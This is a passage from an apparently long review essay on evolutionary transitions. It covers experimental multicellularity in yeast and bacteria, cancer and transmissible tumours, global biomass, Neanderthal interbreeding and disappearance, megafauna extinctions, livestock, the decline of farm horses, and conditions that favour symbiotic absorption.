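Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups were about a hundred times larger on average, but this difference was not statistically significant because group sizes varied widely and there were few independent origins.

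The link with complex bodies is harder to test. All five complex groups develop from a single cell, but five cases are too few for a formal comparison. Fisher and colleagues found no significant correlation between relatedness and complexity. Pentz and colleagues point out that clonal groups have evolved more often in water and aggregating ones more often on land, so the difference in complexity may be due to environment. They also suggest that the five groups' ancestors may have had cells that were unusually good at specialising.

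Relatedness alone also doesn't seem to explain why none of the five aggregating lineages became obligately multicellular. Some of their groups are nearly clonal, with *r* as high as 0.98. At that level, selection favors a cell giving up 10 descendants if this helps the others in its group produce about 10.2 more. Fisher and colleagues think full clonality may be special because it removes the conflict entirely. Another possibility is that cells that spend many generations alone remain under selection to do well alone, however closely related they are when they meet.

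### Snowflake yeast

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues grew ten populations of it and favored cells that sank quickly. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or after the first week spun them briefly in a centrifuge, and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers, branching clusters that the researchers called snowflakes dominated all ten populations. The snowflakes had a 34% advantage over single cells when sinking mattered, and seemed to have a disadvantage of about 10% when it didn't.

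*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the yeast's clustering to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, without which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. As a cluster grows, its cells press against each other until a branch snaps off and starts a new cluster. All the cells in that branch descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster goes through a genetic bottleneck of one cell, even though no cell ever lives alone. The clusters' shape keeps them clonal without any mechanism for controlling cheats.

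Some cells in the snowflakes then began to die in a way that helped the cluster. A dead cell makes a weak link where a branch can break off early. Between the 14th and the 60th transfer, programmed cell death became more common in the most closely studied population, and new clusters shrank from about 40% of their parent's size to about 20%. To check that the deaths were the cause, Ratcliff and colleagues used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in the early snowflakes from 0.2% to 2.7%, and new clusters fell to less than 30% of their parent's size. Smaller offspring grow faster and a parent can make more of them, so the dead cells' genes benefit through their clonal relatives, as Hamilton's rule requires.

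A much longer experiment began in 2018. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, put 15 snowflake populations through 600 daily rounds of growth and settling, about 3,000 generations. Five of the populations could not use oxygen. Their clusters grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and the average radius rose from 16 to 434 thousandths of a millimetre, which means a volume

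(434 / 16)³ ≈ 20,000

times as large. The biggest were more than a millimetre across. At first the cells became longer, which let them pack more loosely and delayed the breaks. Later the branches grew around each other, so a cluster held together even after some of the bonds between its cells had broken. The ancestral clusters were weaker than gelatin, and the evolved ones were about as strong and tough as wood. To make sure that separate clusters weren't simply sticking together, the researchers grew red and green versions of one evolved strain in the same tubes for five days. All 70 clusters they examined were a single colour.

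The ten populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic. Oxygen doesn't reach far into a cluster, so when cells depend on it, large clusters lose more growth than small ones.

By 2025 the experiment had reached 1,000 days and about 5,000 generations. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations, five with each kind of metabolism, and found that all ten had doubled their genomes. Yeast with doubled genomes was dominant by day 50. Doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger.

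These gains can disappear. When the researchers grew the evolved yeast for 70 days on agar, where smaller groups do better, most populations evolved smaller clusters, and 22 of 40 lost some of their extra DNA. The largest strains also occasionally produced colonies that could no longer form visible clusters. Tong and colleagues still describe snowflake yeast as undifferentiated, though Ratcliff and colleagues had called its programmed cell death a simple division of labour. After five thousand generations, the yeast forms large, tough clusters but nothing like the specialised tissues of an animal.

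The researchers chose settling because it is easy to apply, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that it isn't meant to imitate any particular pressure in nature. Predators are a more natural reason to be large. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, single-celled algae lived with a predator for 50 weeks, about 750 generations. Two of the five populations evolved simple multicellular forms, and none of the predator-free controls did. The new forms kept their structure through four more years without predators. So simple groups evolve easily, which fits the many separate origins of multicellularity in nature.

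### Which level selection acts on

Pentz and colleagues tested directly in yeast whether clonal groups adapt differently from mixed ones. They engineered two strains that differed in only two genes. One formed snowflakes. The other, called floc yeast, made a sticky surface protein that made separate cells clump together. The researchers evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting for both fast growth and fast settling, and then competed the evolved yeast against its ancestors.

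| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Settling speed, compared with ancestor | 1.3 times | 12 times |
| Fitness gain during growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| Fitness gain during settling | 28% | 3% (not significant) |

Floc yeast evolved to sink twelve times as fast as its ancestor when grown alone, but it had almost no advantage when the two settled together, because the evolved cells stuck to their competitors and carried them down too. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that cells group only with their own kind, evolved floc scored about 0.06 and snowflakes scored 1. A mutation that improves a snowflake group benefits only the cells that carry it, so selection can improve the groups. Most of the lasting gains in floc came instead from individual cells growing faster.

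This is causal evidence, which a comparison of living species can't provide. But floc yeast gained more fitness overall than clonal yeast, 15% compared with 7%. Clonal groups are also more exposed to chance, because a useful mutation stays in a few clusters that may happen not to settle in time, while in floc it can spread into many groups.

### When cheats become seeds

Cheats can help a group to reproduce. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* needs oxygen, which runs short in still broth. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Making glue uses energy, so further mutants that make none but still benefit from the mat soon appear and multiply until it falls apart. But these cheats can also swim off and mutate back into glue-makers, so they could start new mats.

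In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues built a life cycle around this possibility. A single glue-making type founded each mat. After six days the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where some had to mutate back to glue-making within three days. One of the new glue-makers then founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats produced no cheats in time.

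They then divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and let the lines in each set compete. In every generation, about five of the eight lines failed, and copies of surviving lines from the same set replaced them. In a control treatment on the same schedule, they discarded the cheats and passed on only glue-makers.

After ten generations, the lines that used cheats as seeds left more daughter mats than their ancestors did, although their mats contained fewer cells. The control lines also improved, but their cells' better growth was enough to explain the whole improvement. Only the cycle with cheats made groups more successful while their cells did worse.

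The lines that used cheats had become better at switching between the two forms on time. In one set, a mutation in a DNA repair gene turned a second gene into a switch for glue-making. The second gene contains a run of seven identical DNA letters, and without normal repair the run easily gained or lost a letter, which turned glue-making off or on. Switching had previously depended on rare, random mutations, but now it was something like a simple programme of development. When the researchers restored the repair gene, switching became slower and less reliable.

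Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the result as a decoupling of the group's fitness from that of its cells, but this depends on the time span. They measured cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over many generations, the cells in a surviving line leave far more descendants than those in a line that died out. The groups also depended on the experimenters, who kept the mats apart, picked the founders and replaced the failures. This made the experimenters a scaffold, like the sorting machine that kept bacteria in fungal spores. The experiment is good evidence of what selection can do once groups reproduce, but it doesn't show how groups began to reproduce outside a laboratory.

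### How bodies restrain their cells

Growing from a single cell makes a body clonal at first, but it doesn't keep the body clonal, because every cell division can introduce mutations. The National Research Council's *IDR Team Summary 8* (2015) puts the number of cells in a human body at 10 to 70 trillion. Reaching that number from one egg takes at least 43 to 46 rounds of doubling. Large animals therefore need ways to stop mutant cells from multiplying.

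Some of these restraints are inside the cell. Specialised cells can divide only a limited number of times, and cells that are damaged or no longer needed can dismantle themselves through programmed cell death. Others come from neighbouring cells. The National Research Council describes normal cells that grew out of control in a dish, and tumour cells that behaved normally again in the right surroundings.

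The immune system monitors cells from outside. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells can kill cells whose fragments look abnormal. Some cancer cells escape by displaying fewer fragments, but other immune cells attack cells that display too few.

A separate germline removes the long-term reward for cheating. Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. A mutant skin cell may outmultiply its neighbours, but its descendants can't get into the next generation. Plants generally separate their germline later, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in seeds. However, stiff walls hold plant cells in place, so a plant tumour can't easily spread through the body.

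Cancer develops when a line of cells collects mutations that defeat several of these restraints. The cells keep dividing past their limit, survive signals to die and avoid the immune system. In metastasis, some leave their tissue and grow elsewhere in the body. Selection among cells favours each of these steps, but an ordinary cancer dies with its host. Each new body grows from a single cell and does not inherit its parents' tumours, so cancer has to evolve anew in each body, while the body's defences have improved by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years.

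### Cancers that leave the body

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading to other animals. Besides the dog tumour, Rainey lists the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils and several cancers that arose independently in clams, mussels and other bivalves. Dogs pass their tumour on mainly by mating and devils by biting, while the bivalve cells can drift through seawater. In each case the tumour cells must survive in a body whose immune system would normally reject foreign tissue.

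These tumours are the clearest known cases of a part of a body becoming an independent lineage. They show that absorption into a body is not always permanent, even for cells whose ancestors had been parts of animals for more than half a billion years. But unlike their single-celled ancestors, the escaped cells can grow only inside other animals of the same or a related species, and would die out with their hosts.

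Rainey points out that a rogue lineage could instead become part of how a body reproduces, as the cheats in the *Pseudomonas* mats did. A germline and a transmissible cancer are both lines of cells that outlast the body they came from. The germline can continue only by building another working body, so its interests largely match the body's, while the cancer gains from any host it can infect.

### The cells that stayed single

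Most living things are still single cells, although multicellular organisms make up most of life's weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each major group of organisms contains.

| Group | Carbon (billions of tonnes) | Mostly single-celled? |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | No |
| Bacteria | 70 | Yes |
| Fungi | 12 | No |
| Archaea | 7 | Yes |
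| Protists (other eukaryotes) | 4 | Yes |
| Animals | 2 | No |

The mostly single-celled groups add up to 81 billion tonnes, about 15% of the 545 billion total. Counting individuals gives such a different answer because bodies vary so much in size. *The sizes of life* finds that living mass is concentrated at the two extremes, in microbes of about 10⁻¹⁵ grams and in plants and other large organisms of about 10⁷ grams, or ten tonnes, so one such plant weighs as much as 10²² of those microbes.

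Many bacteria live deep underground, so the estimate of their mass could be wrong by a factor of about nine, compared with 1.2 for plants, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*. That puts bacteria between 8 and 630 billion tonnes, so they could outweigh plants. *The Woody Planet* attributes about 70% of plant mass to the stems and trunks of trees, and most of the cells in wood are dead. Without the wood, plants would weigh about 135 billion tonnes, still almost twice the central estimate for bacteria.

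Bodies have therefore become a very large part of life without eliminating single-celled life. In an interview with the University of Oxford, Roberta Fisher explained that many lineages never made the full transition because being a single cell still has big advantages. Single cells can persist even under conditions that favour clusters. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes ten populations of another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, that all evolved snowflakes but still contained single cells at the end of the experiment. Even the closest living relatives of animals, the choanoflagellates, are single-celled or form small colonies.

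The census covers only the present, so it doesn't show how much single-celled life there was before plants covered the land, or which kinds disappeared as bodies spread. Ratcliff and colleagues note that the first steps towards multicellularity happened more than 200 million years ago and that the transitional forms have since died out. Larger bodies may have eaten or outcompeted them, but so few left fossils that biologists can't say how often that happened.

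## Humans and the species they met: Neanderthals, wild mammals, livestock and horses

The spread of *Homo sapiens* is the only one of the five cases in which the newly dominant agent could foresee some of its effects on others and choose differently. Farmers chose which bulls to breed, but much of what happened to other species was unplanned, and nothing suggests that anyone decided to exterminate the mammoth. The spread of humans is not a transition in individuality, because humans, cattle and horses still reproduce separately and no larger organism contains them.

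### Interbreeding with Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans from Africa reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024, *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*). The two groups had children together, and living people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA on average, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4% (*Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*).

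Geneticists date the mixing from the length of the Neanderthal pieces. Chromosomes exchange segments whenever eggs and sperm form, so a piece of Neanderthal DNA tends to get shorter over time. After *t* generations, the average piece is about

100 / *t* centimorgans

long, where a centimorgan is a length of DNA with about a 1% chance of breaking in one generation. Ten generations after mixing, the pieces average 10 centimorgans. After 500 generations they average 0.2.

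Ancient genomes give better dates for the mixing because their pieces of Neanderthal DNA have had less time to break up. Sümer and colleagues studied people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and dated the mixing to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024) used more than 300 genomes from the past 50,000 years and dated it to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Both studies trace nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people to one shared period of mixing.

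So far, the mixing between Neanderthals and modern humans looks one-sided. All 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports no recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16 Neanderthals with suitable DNA who lived in the last 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared. Mixing would be expected to leave several stretches of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan in the ten genomes tested, but the longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. Children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among modern humans, or the mixing may have reached only a few Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

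Modern humans also interbred with the Denisovans, an Asian group related to Neanderthals. Denisovan DNA makes up to about 5% of the genome in some people from New Guinea and the Philippines, but well under 1% in most of mainland Asia. Researchers have found too few Denisovan remains to say when or why the group disappeared.

### Why Neanderthals disappeared

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) lists the main explanations for the disappearance as a shrinking population, environmental change, competition with modern humans and genetic assimilation.

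Another proposal is that Neanderthals declined genetically. They had little genetic diversity. Sümer and colleagues found that a Neanderthal's two copies of its genome differed at about 2 positions in 10,000, compared with 7 or 8 in the people from Ranis and Zlatý kůň. Harmful mutations can build up in small populations, as they have in *Buchnera*. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for such a build-up using three measures, none of which differed significantly between early and late Neanderthals. The best-preserved genome, from a Belgian cave, also showed no sign of recent inbreeding. This is good evidence that Neanderthals were not getting steadily less healthy, but they could have had a constant burden of harmful mutations that mattered more once competitors arrived.

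Amadei and colleagues show that Neanderthals could in principle have disappeared without any deaths beyond the usual ones. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and have children there, until modern human DNA has replaced almost all of the Neanderthal DNA after 10,000 to 30,000 years. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how little mixing this takes. If newcomers supply 1% of a population's genes in each generation, the original share left after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, is

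0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2%. However, late Neanderthals should then have had more and more modern human DNA, and the 16 studied so far had none that was recent. The overlap in Europe was also probably shorter than 10,000 years. Dilution may have happened in places without ancient DNA, but it doesn't fit the evidence from northwestern Europe.

Some groups of modern humans disappeared at around the same time. Sümer and colleagues estimate that the population at Ranis and Zlatý kůň had only about 300 breeding members, and they found no trace of its DNA in later people. Early modern humans from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and from one Romanian cave also left no known trace in later people's DNA. Small groups of either kind could evidently die out, whether from cold, hunger, disease or bad luck. But other modern humans could later resettle the land, while Neanderthals eventually had no groups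 left to do so. Competition could explain why, but researchers can't yet use the genomes to separate its effects from those of climate.

### Absorbed or wiped out?

Neanderthals have billions of living descendants, so they were not strictly eliminated. Their DNA makes up two per cent of the genomes of 6.5 billion people, which is equivalent in quantity to 130 million complete genomes. That is far more than the number of Neanderthals who can ever have been alive at once, although it consists of the same scattered fragments copied many times.

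Most of those fragments seem to do little. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns* describes how natural selection rapidly removed harmful Neanderthal DNA early on, and suggests that most of the rest has had no noticeable effect on survival. There are exceptions, such as the variants related to immunity, skin colour and metabolism mentioned in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024). A modern human can live without Neanderthal DNA, but most complex cells would die without their mitochondria, even though mitochondria have only a handful of genes left.

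Some Neanderthals had children whose descendants lived as modern humans, so modern humans absorbed those family lines. Most Neanderthal groups appear to have left no descendants, and nobody has lived as a Neanderthal for about 40,000 years. As with the dog whose tumour cells still spread, we can learn little from the survival of some genes about what happened to the way of life they came from. For Neanderthals as a people, "wiped out" is closer to the truth than "absorbed", as long as it doesn't imply deliberate killing.

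### Hunting or climate

Large wild animals fared badly almost everywhere modern humans went. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more and lived within roughly the past 129,000 years. Only 11 survived, including three elephant species and four rhinoceros species. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros, and they died out at very different times.

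| Place | When many large animals disappeared (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000–40,000 |
| Japan | 25,000–16,000 |
| The Americas | from 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 |
| Antilles | about 4,000 |
| Madagascar | about 1,000 |
| New Zealand | about 600 |

This order broadly follows the spread of people. Losses were lighter in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for much longer. Svenning and colleagues suggest that these animals had adapted to human hunters, or that the most vulnerable species had already died out.

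The main argument against climate as the cause is that the same animals had survived similar changes before. Ice ages had occurred about every 100,000 years for a million years, some more severe than the most recent one, without wiping out large mammals in this way. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age. Earlier changes in climate also killed off trees and shellfish, while the recent extinctions mostly hit large land animals.

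Scientists can date some of the declines with the spores of fungi that grow on dung. If a layer of lake mud contains few spores, large plant-eaters were probably rare nearby when it formed. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. In Australia, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. The tusks of the last mastodons, relatives of elephants, show that they were maturing earlier than before, which would be unexpected if they were starving.

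Hunting explains why size mattered, because large mammals have few young and take years to mature. Suppose hunting shrinks a herd of 100,000 by 1% a year. Fewer than 100 animals are left after about 690 years, but the herd shrinks by only about a quarter over a 30-year hunting life. People could have hunted a species to extinction without intending to or even noticing.

The case is weaker in some regions than in others. Svenning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a kill site in Australia or New Guinea. *Australia’s First Peoples* (2025) concludes that people cut one extinct kangaroo's bone, which once looked like evidence of butchery there, after it had dried out or, more likely, fossilised. In South America, people and large mammals overlapped for thousands of years, so people can't have wiped them out suddenly, though they could still have caused a slow decline.

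Experts still disagree about whether humans or climate caused the extinction of large animals in the late Quaternary. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23% to climate and 20% to both, while most of the others named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by 36% to 17%, while those in journals on the geology and climate of the period favoured climate by 31% to 15%. Global studies overwhelmingly attributed the extinctions to humans, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attributed them to climate.

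These counts measure opinion rather than the strength of the evidence, but the split by scale is informative. Climate could have driven a cold-loving species extinct in Siberia, but that would not explain why large animals also disappeared from tropical forests and, much later, from New Zealand. The global pattern makes humans the more likely main cause, with climate adding to the pressure on some species. The share of each cause in a particular region is much less certain, as *Destructive by nature* (2025) reports that two elaborate modelling studies reached opposite conclusions.

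Earlier humans hunted large animals too, but apparently with less effect. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (2025) used simulations to estimate how far hunting reduced the amount of vegetation that large animals ate. The reduction was up to 39% for Neanderthals in the warm period before the last ice age, and up to 82% for modern humans after that ice age.

Some species survived longer in refuges. Tasmanian devils and thylacines (striped marsupial predators) disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced dingoes, but survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Devils still live there, but thylacines died out after European colonists arrived.

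### More cattle, less freedom

People kept a few large species and bred them in enormous numbers. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that has survived only in domesticated form since its last known wild member died in Poland in 1627. This counts as keeping rather than absorption because humans can live without cattle.

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the total weight of the world's living mammals. For wild land mammals, they collected population counts for 392 species and used a statistical model to estimate the populations of 4,413 others.

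| Group | Weight (millions of tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock, all species | 630 |
| Cattle alone | 420 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Domestic pigs alone | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Domestic dogs | 20 |

Livestock outweigh all wild land mammals about 30 to 1. The ecologist Luca Santini and his colleagues objected that the estimate for wild mammals was too low. They multiplied local population densities by the area each species occupies and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that researchers tend to measure density where animals are common, and that the method would imply Australia has 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person. Even at 55 million tonnes, wild land mammals would weigh less than a tenth as much as livestock.

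The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates from limited data that in the 1850s wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes, about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, while humans and domesticated mammals have reached about 1,100 million.

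By total weight, cattle are the most successful mammals on Earth, but they have much less freedom than the aurochs had. Aurochs found their own food and mates, whereas a farmer typically decides where a cow lives, when she breeds, how long she keeps her calf and when she dies.

Animals' welfare, meaning how well life goes for each of them, does not always rise with their numbers or freedom. A cow on good pasture with veterinary care may suffer less from hunger, parasites and predators than an aurochs did, despite having less freedom. A sow on an intensive farm may spend much of her pregnancy in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Farmers usually slaughter pigs raised for meat at around six months, although pigs can live for more than ten years. Crowding can increase numbers while lowering welfare, because it makes meat cheaper and people buy more of it.

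Wild animals can also become numerous without losing their freedom. North America has about 45 million white-tailed deer, roughly as many as before European colonisation. Their numbers recovered sharply over the past century, and Greenspoon and colleagues think the decline of wolves probably helped. The deer move and breed freely, though many starve in hard winters.

### How engines replaced working horses

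Horses depended on people much as cattle did, but people kept them mainly for work. Farms in the United States had 21.4 million horses at the start of 1915, when the long decline began, according to a 1944 newspaper report. Mules peaked ten years later at 5.9 million. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a Department of Agriculture report, gives the combined numbers for later years.

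| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 |
| 1930 | 19.1 |
| 1940 | 14.5 |
| 1950 | 7.8 |
| 1958 | 3.3 |

The website *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* lists just over 3 million horses and mules in 1960, consistent with this trend. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). A tractor did more work in less time, and Csorba cites a 1943 study in which replacing mules with tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Tractors gave farmers another way to get the work done, and farmers then decided how many horses to keep, which is different from one species competing with another.

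Much of the early decline in horses and mules could have happened without killing. If a farm horse lives for about 20 years, roughly 5% of a stable herd dies each year, so farmers could shrink their herds by breeding too few replacements. Mules are almost always sterile, so nearly every mule existed because someone had bred a mare with a donkey. In the 1920s the combined population fell by about 3% a year. From 1950 to 1958 it fell by about 10% a year, which is hard to explain without more slaughter or other early deaths.

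Slaughter did increase, from about 19,000 horses and mules killed for animal food in federally inspected plants in 1940 to more than 357,000 in 1952, the peak year. Csorba's figures add up to about 3.4 million from 1940 to 1958, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. From 1948 on, the number killed averaged about 40% of the yearly fall in the population. Slaughter accounted for a smaller share of all deaths, because foals replaced some of the dead and total deaths therefore exceeded the fall.

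The animals that remained did little work. About a third of farms still used horses or mules in 1956, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days. The animals mostly pulled light equipment such as planters and cultivators. They lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where labour was cheap and a tractor often cost more than the farm could justify. Two southern regions had 17% of the country's horses and mules in 1920 and more than 38% in 1958, although the numbers fell there too.

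Other uses eventually stopped the decline. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* places the low point for horses, mules and donkeys in the 1970s, followed by a slow recovery to 3.7 million in 2002, counting only animals on farms. People now keep most American horses for riding, racing and sport, but some horses still herd cattle, and others pull ploughs and buggies in Amish communities.

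## What the cases have in common: conditions that favoured absorption

Absorption happened in only some of the five cases, and agents that stayed outside often fared differently from those that joined.

| New agent | Older agents | Those that joined | Those that stayed outside | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-producing cyanobacteria | Microbes living without oxygen | None | Many adapted or survived in refuges; losses unknown | About 300 million years for oxygen to become permanent in the air |
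| Cells with mitochondria | A bacterium and its archaeal host | Both lost their independence | Free-living relatives of both survive; the host's closest relatives died out | Perhaps 400–500 million years from the merger to the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes |
| Later hosts, such as algae and insects | Cyanobacteria and other bacteria | A few became organelles; many decayed, and hosts replaced some | Free-living relatives survive | The partnerships are between 12 million and 2 billion years old |
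| Multicellular bodies | Single cells | Most cell lines die with the body; the germline continues | Mostly single-celled groups hold about 15% of living carbon | Two months for simple clusters in the laboratory; unknown in nature |
| Modern humans | Neanderthals and large mammals | Some Neanderthal family lines absorbed; livestock kept | Most Neanderthal groups and 46 of the 57 largest plant-eating land mammals died out | At least 5,000 years for Neanderthals; up to 60,000 for large mammals |

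The chloroplast comes closest to a newcomer absorbing an older agent. Complex cells were fairly new when one of them took in a cyanobacterium, and cyanobacteria had already been changing the planet for hundreds of millions of years. The other cases fit this pattern less well. Neither partner in the mitochondrial merger was a new and dominant kind of agent, and a body consists of the same cells it is supposed to have absorbed.

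Five cases are too few for a statistical comparison. Most of the evidence about what favours absorption comes from the later partnerships between hosts and bacteria, because these include many living examples that biologists can take apart and test.

Six conditions may favour absorption: the older agent supplies something the newcomer can't easily make, the two stay in contact for a long time, they pass to the next generation together, something limits the conflict between them, the older agent needs few resources to maintain, and no substitute for it exists. West and colleagues reduce the requirements to two, a benefit from cooperation and a mechanism that unites the partners' interests. They also distinguish the formation of a cooperative group from its later transformation into an organism. Biologists understand the first step much better than the second, and they understand mergers between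 species least of all.

### Something the newcomer can't cheaply make

Partners from different species usually meet this condition from the start, while relatives usually meet it only once they specialise. For instance, in some cyanobacteria that live in groups, most cells photosynthesise and others fix nitrogen, because oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the nitrogen-fixing enzyme.

Hosts seem to depend more on partners that meet a constant need. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) collected experiments on 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. In each experiment, researchers removed the bacteria and measured how the hosts fared, for example by their survival or number of offspring. Hosts did 43% worse on average without bacteria that supplied nutrients, and 28% worse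 without bacteria that defended them against parasites or disease. A host needs food in every generation but needs a defender only when enemies are around. The gap may be partly an artefact, though, because a defender's measured value depends on how many enemies the experimenter introduces.

Being useful can also get an older agent killed. Hunters had to kill a mammoth to get its meat, and a mammoth that one group spared could end up feeding another. By contrast, a farmer who slaughters all his cows has no calves the next year and bears the loss himself. So usefulness favours survival mainly when the newcomer can itself expect to gain from keeping the older agent alive.

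### Lasting contact

Partners that stay together can lose the ability to live apart. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of microbes that feed one another, describes *E. coli* that evolved alongside *Salmonella enterica* and acquired a mutation that made it release the sugar galactose. The mutation spread because the exchange benefited both species, but it slowed the growth of *E. coli* living alone. Hosts lose abilities too. According to West and colleagues, some worms can no longer excrete their own waste and rely on bacteria to process it, and some corals can no longer make the amino acid cysteine, which their symbionts provide.

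However, the length of a partnership doesn't predict dependence well. Fisher and colleagues found ages for 54 of their 106 partnerships, and saw no significant link between age and how much the host suffered when it lost its bacteria. Such ages are hard to estimate, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Hosts were not significantly more dependent on bacteria inside their cells than on bacteria elsewhere in the body, although the difference was close to significant.

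People have lived with cattle for about ten thousand years without merging with them, although cattle have come to depend heavily on farmers.

### Passing to the next generation together

Vertical transmission has the best experimental support of the six conditions. In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested it with a virus that infects *E. coli* without killing it. The virus can spread to new bacteria, but it also passes to both daughter cells when its host divides. When they prevented the virus from spreading to new hosts, less harmful variants replaced more harmful ones, because a virus in a slow-growing bacterium now left fewer copies.

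Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, ran a similar test in animals. Jellyfish normally pick up their algae from seawater. They made some algae pass only from parent to offspring and let others spread between unrelated jellyfish (horizontal transmission). The horizontally transmitted algae came to multiply faster inside their hosts and leave them at a higher rate, and these hosts grew and reproduced less.

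Yet wild algae, which mostly spread horizontally, are usually good for their hosts. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm that algae did and their own success, which may stop the algae from becoming ever more harmful. Hosts can also reward good partners or punish bad ones. West and colleagues describe how legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that supply them best, and how certain squid eliminate luminous bacteria that fail to glow. These sanctions can maintain cooperation between partners that meet anew in each generation, but they may not suppress conflict enough to produce a new organism.

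In one experiment, cooperation survived horizontal transmission. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, worked with a virus that, to their surprise, made its bacterial host grow faster. They transferred the cultures 20 times. In some, they added uninfected bacteria at each transfer, up to half of the total, to give the virus new hosts. The infected bacteria from these cultures evolved the fastest growth, but their viruses no longer helped the original strain of bacteria. The benefit now depended on changes in the bacteria that had evolved alongside the virus.

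In 18 other cultures, Shapiro and colleagues added no fresh hosts, so the virus had to rely mostly on vertical transmission. At the end, they could recover free virus from only three of these cultures. A partner that can't infect new hosts may disappear, because any daughter cell that doesn't inherit it starts a line without it.

Two viruses came close to merging under these pressures. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment in which Bull and Joel Sachs made two viruses, f1 and IKe, share the same bacteria for 50 rounds. Sharing was bad for both at first. By about the 20th round, IKe had lost its own coat and depended on f1 for one. By the end, f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as before and IKe 1,000 times as many, and the genomes of both were often packed together in a single coat.

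The comparison across species supports the same conclusion as most of the experiments. In Fisher and colleagues' data, hosts lost 52% of their fitness without vertically transmitted bacteria and 21% without horizontally transmitted ones. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how the species were related, though with a wide margin of error. Hosts lost the most fitness, 61%, without vertically transmitted bacteria that fed them, but only 19% without horizontally transmitted ones that fed them.

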